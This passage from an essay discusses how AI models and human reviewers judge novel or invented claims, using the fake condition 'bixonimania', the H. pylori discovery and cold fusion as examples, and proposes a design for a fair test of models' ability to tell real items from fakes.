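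Judgements of novelty also differ greatly between AI systems. *PRISM* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer judged the work novel in 83% of its comments on novelty and another in 41%, compared with 62% for people. It also points out that a claim of novelty looks well supported whenever a search finds no similar earlier work. Bixonimania would easily pass that check because nobody had described it before, though a fact-checker would find the same lack of results suspicious.

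Some studies use later citations to check reviewers' judgement. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human scores correlated with citations at 0.568 across 126 papers, compared with 0.380 for the best AI method. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trained a model on citation counts and tested it on papers that reviewers had rejected but that later appeared elsewhere. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the model's ranking correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers. This suggests that training can help models recognise good work that reviewers reject. But citations measure attention rather than truth, and work on the invented condition bixonimania was also cited.

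### Stomach bacteria and cold fusion

In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, Australia, reported in *The Lancet* that they had found an unidentified curved bacterium in stomach samples from 58 of 100 patients. Nearly all the patients with ulcers had it, and Marshall and Warren suggested it might be a cause. Many specialists were sceptical because they blamed ulcers on acid and stress and thought bacteria could not survive in the stomach. An American study of more than 1,000 stomach samples had found no bacteria in 1954. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium, by then called *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

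A reader in 1984 could easily have traced the hospital and both doctors. The doctors had examined consecutive patients instead of picking convincing ones, and they described their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Warren had used a silver stain, which shows the bacterium much better than the stain in the 1954 study, so the older result was weaker evidence than it looked. These facts made it very likely that the bacterium existed, but they did not show that it caused ulcers, because it might have been growing in stomachs that were already damaged.

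The reader should therefore have believed the first claim and kept an open mind about the second. The finding was so new that having only one research group behind it was no reason for suspicion. Bixonimania fails at a much earlier stage of checking, because its author, university and city do not exist.

Good provenance does not guarantee that a finding is correct. In March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They were well known, so a reader who judged by reputation would have trusted them at least as much as two doctors in Perth. The one clue was that they held a press conference before publishing enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. Most laboratories that tried could not reproduce the result, which settled the matter. Checking provenance can show within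 minutes that a report comes from real researchers, but finding out whether they are right may take years. Until then, a model does best to describe the claim and say who made it.

### A fair test

A test of both errors could supply each model with a set of documents about real and invented things and ask about them in ordinary language. It would need several features that no published test seems to combine:

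- **Matched names.** Each fake should have a name of the same kind as a real one, as with dimicillin and ampicillin. Otherwise a model could succeed by spotting odd names.
- **Equal numbers of sources.** If each real disease has ten documents and each fake has one, a model can do well by counting. Each item should have one document, of similar length, style and date.
- **Fresh real items.** US regulators approve around 50 new drugs in a typical year, and biologists name many new microbes. The tester should use only those that appeared after the newest model's training data ended, and first confirm that the models know nothing about them.
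- **Unpublished fakes.** The tester should supply the documents directly or through a private search index, so that publicity cannot spoil the names as it spoiled bixonimania.
- **Credit for attribution.** "One preprint, posted last week, reports this" should get full marks for a real item or a fake if that is all the evidence there is. The errors to count are stating a fake as fact and denying that a real thing exists.

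A good attributed answer can be the same for a real item and a fake one, so the tester also needs to ask the model how likely each item is to exist. This should be asked in a separate conversation, because asking can affect how the model behaves afterward. Kanaan and colleagues found that models acted on false notices 15 percentage points more often, on average, when they hadn't first been asked for a rating. The tester can then calculate how often a real item gets a higher probability than a fake one, which measures how well the model distinguishes them without depending on a threshold.

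The real and fake documents must still differ in some way that a careful reader could use, because otherwise nobody could tell them apart and the correct *d'* would be 0. They should differ in provenance, such as whether the authors can be traced, the trial is registered and the institute exists, and the model must be able to look these up. The test should also include some fakes with convincing provenance and some real discoveries from obscure places. If a model still told those apart, the tester should suspect that something else was giving the fakes away, most likely the way they were written.
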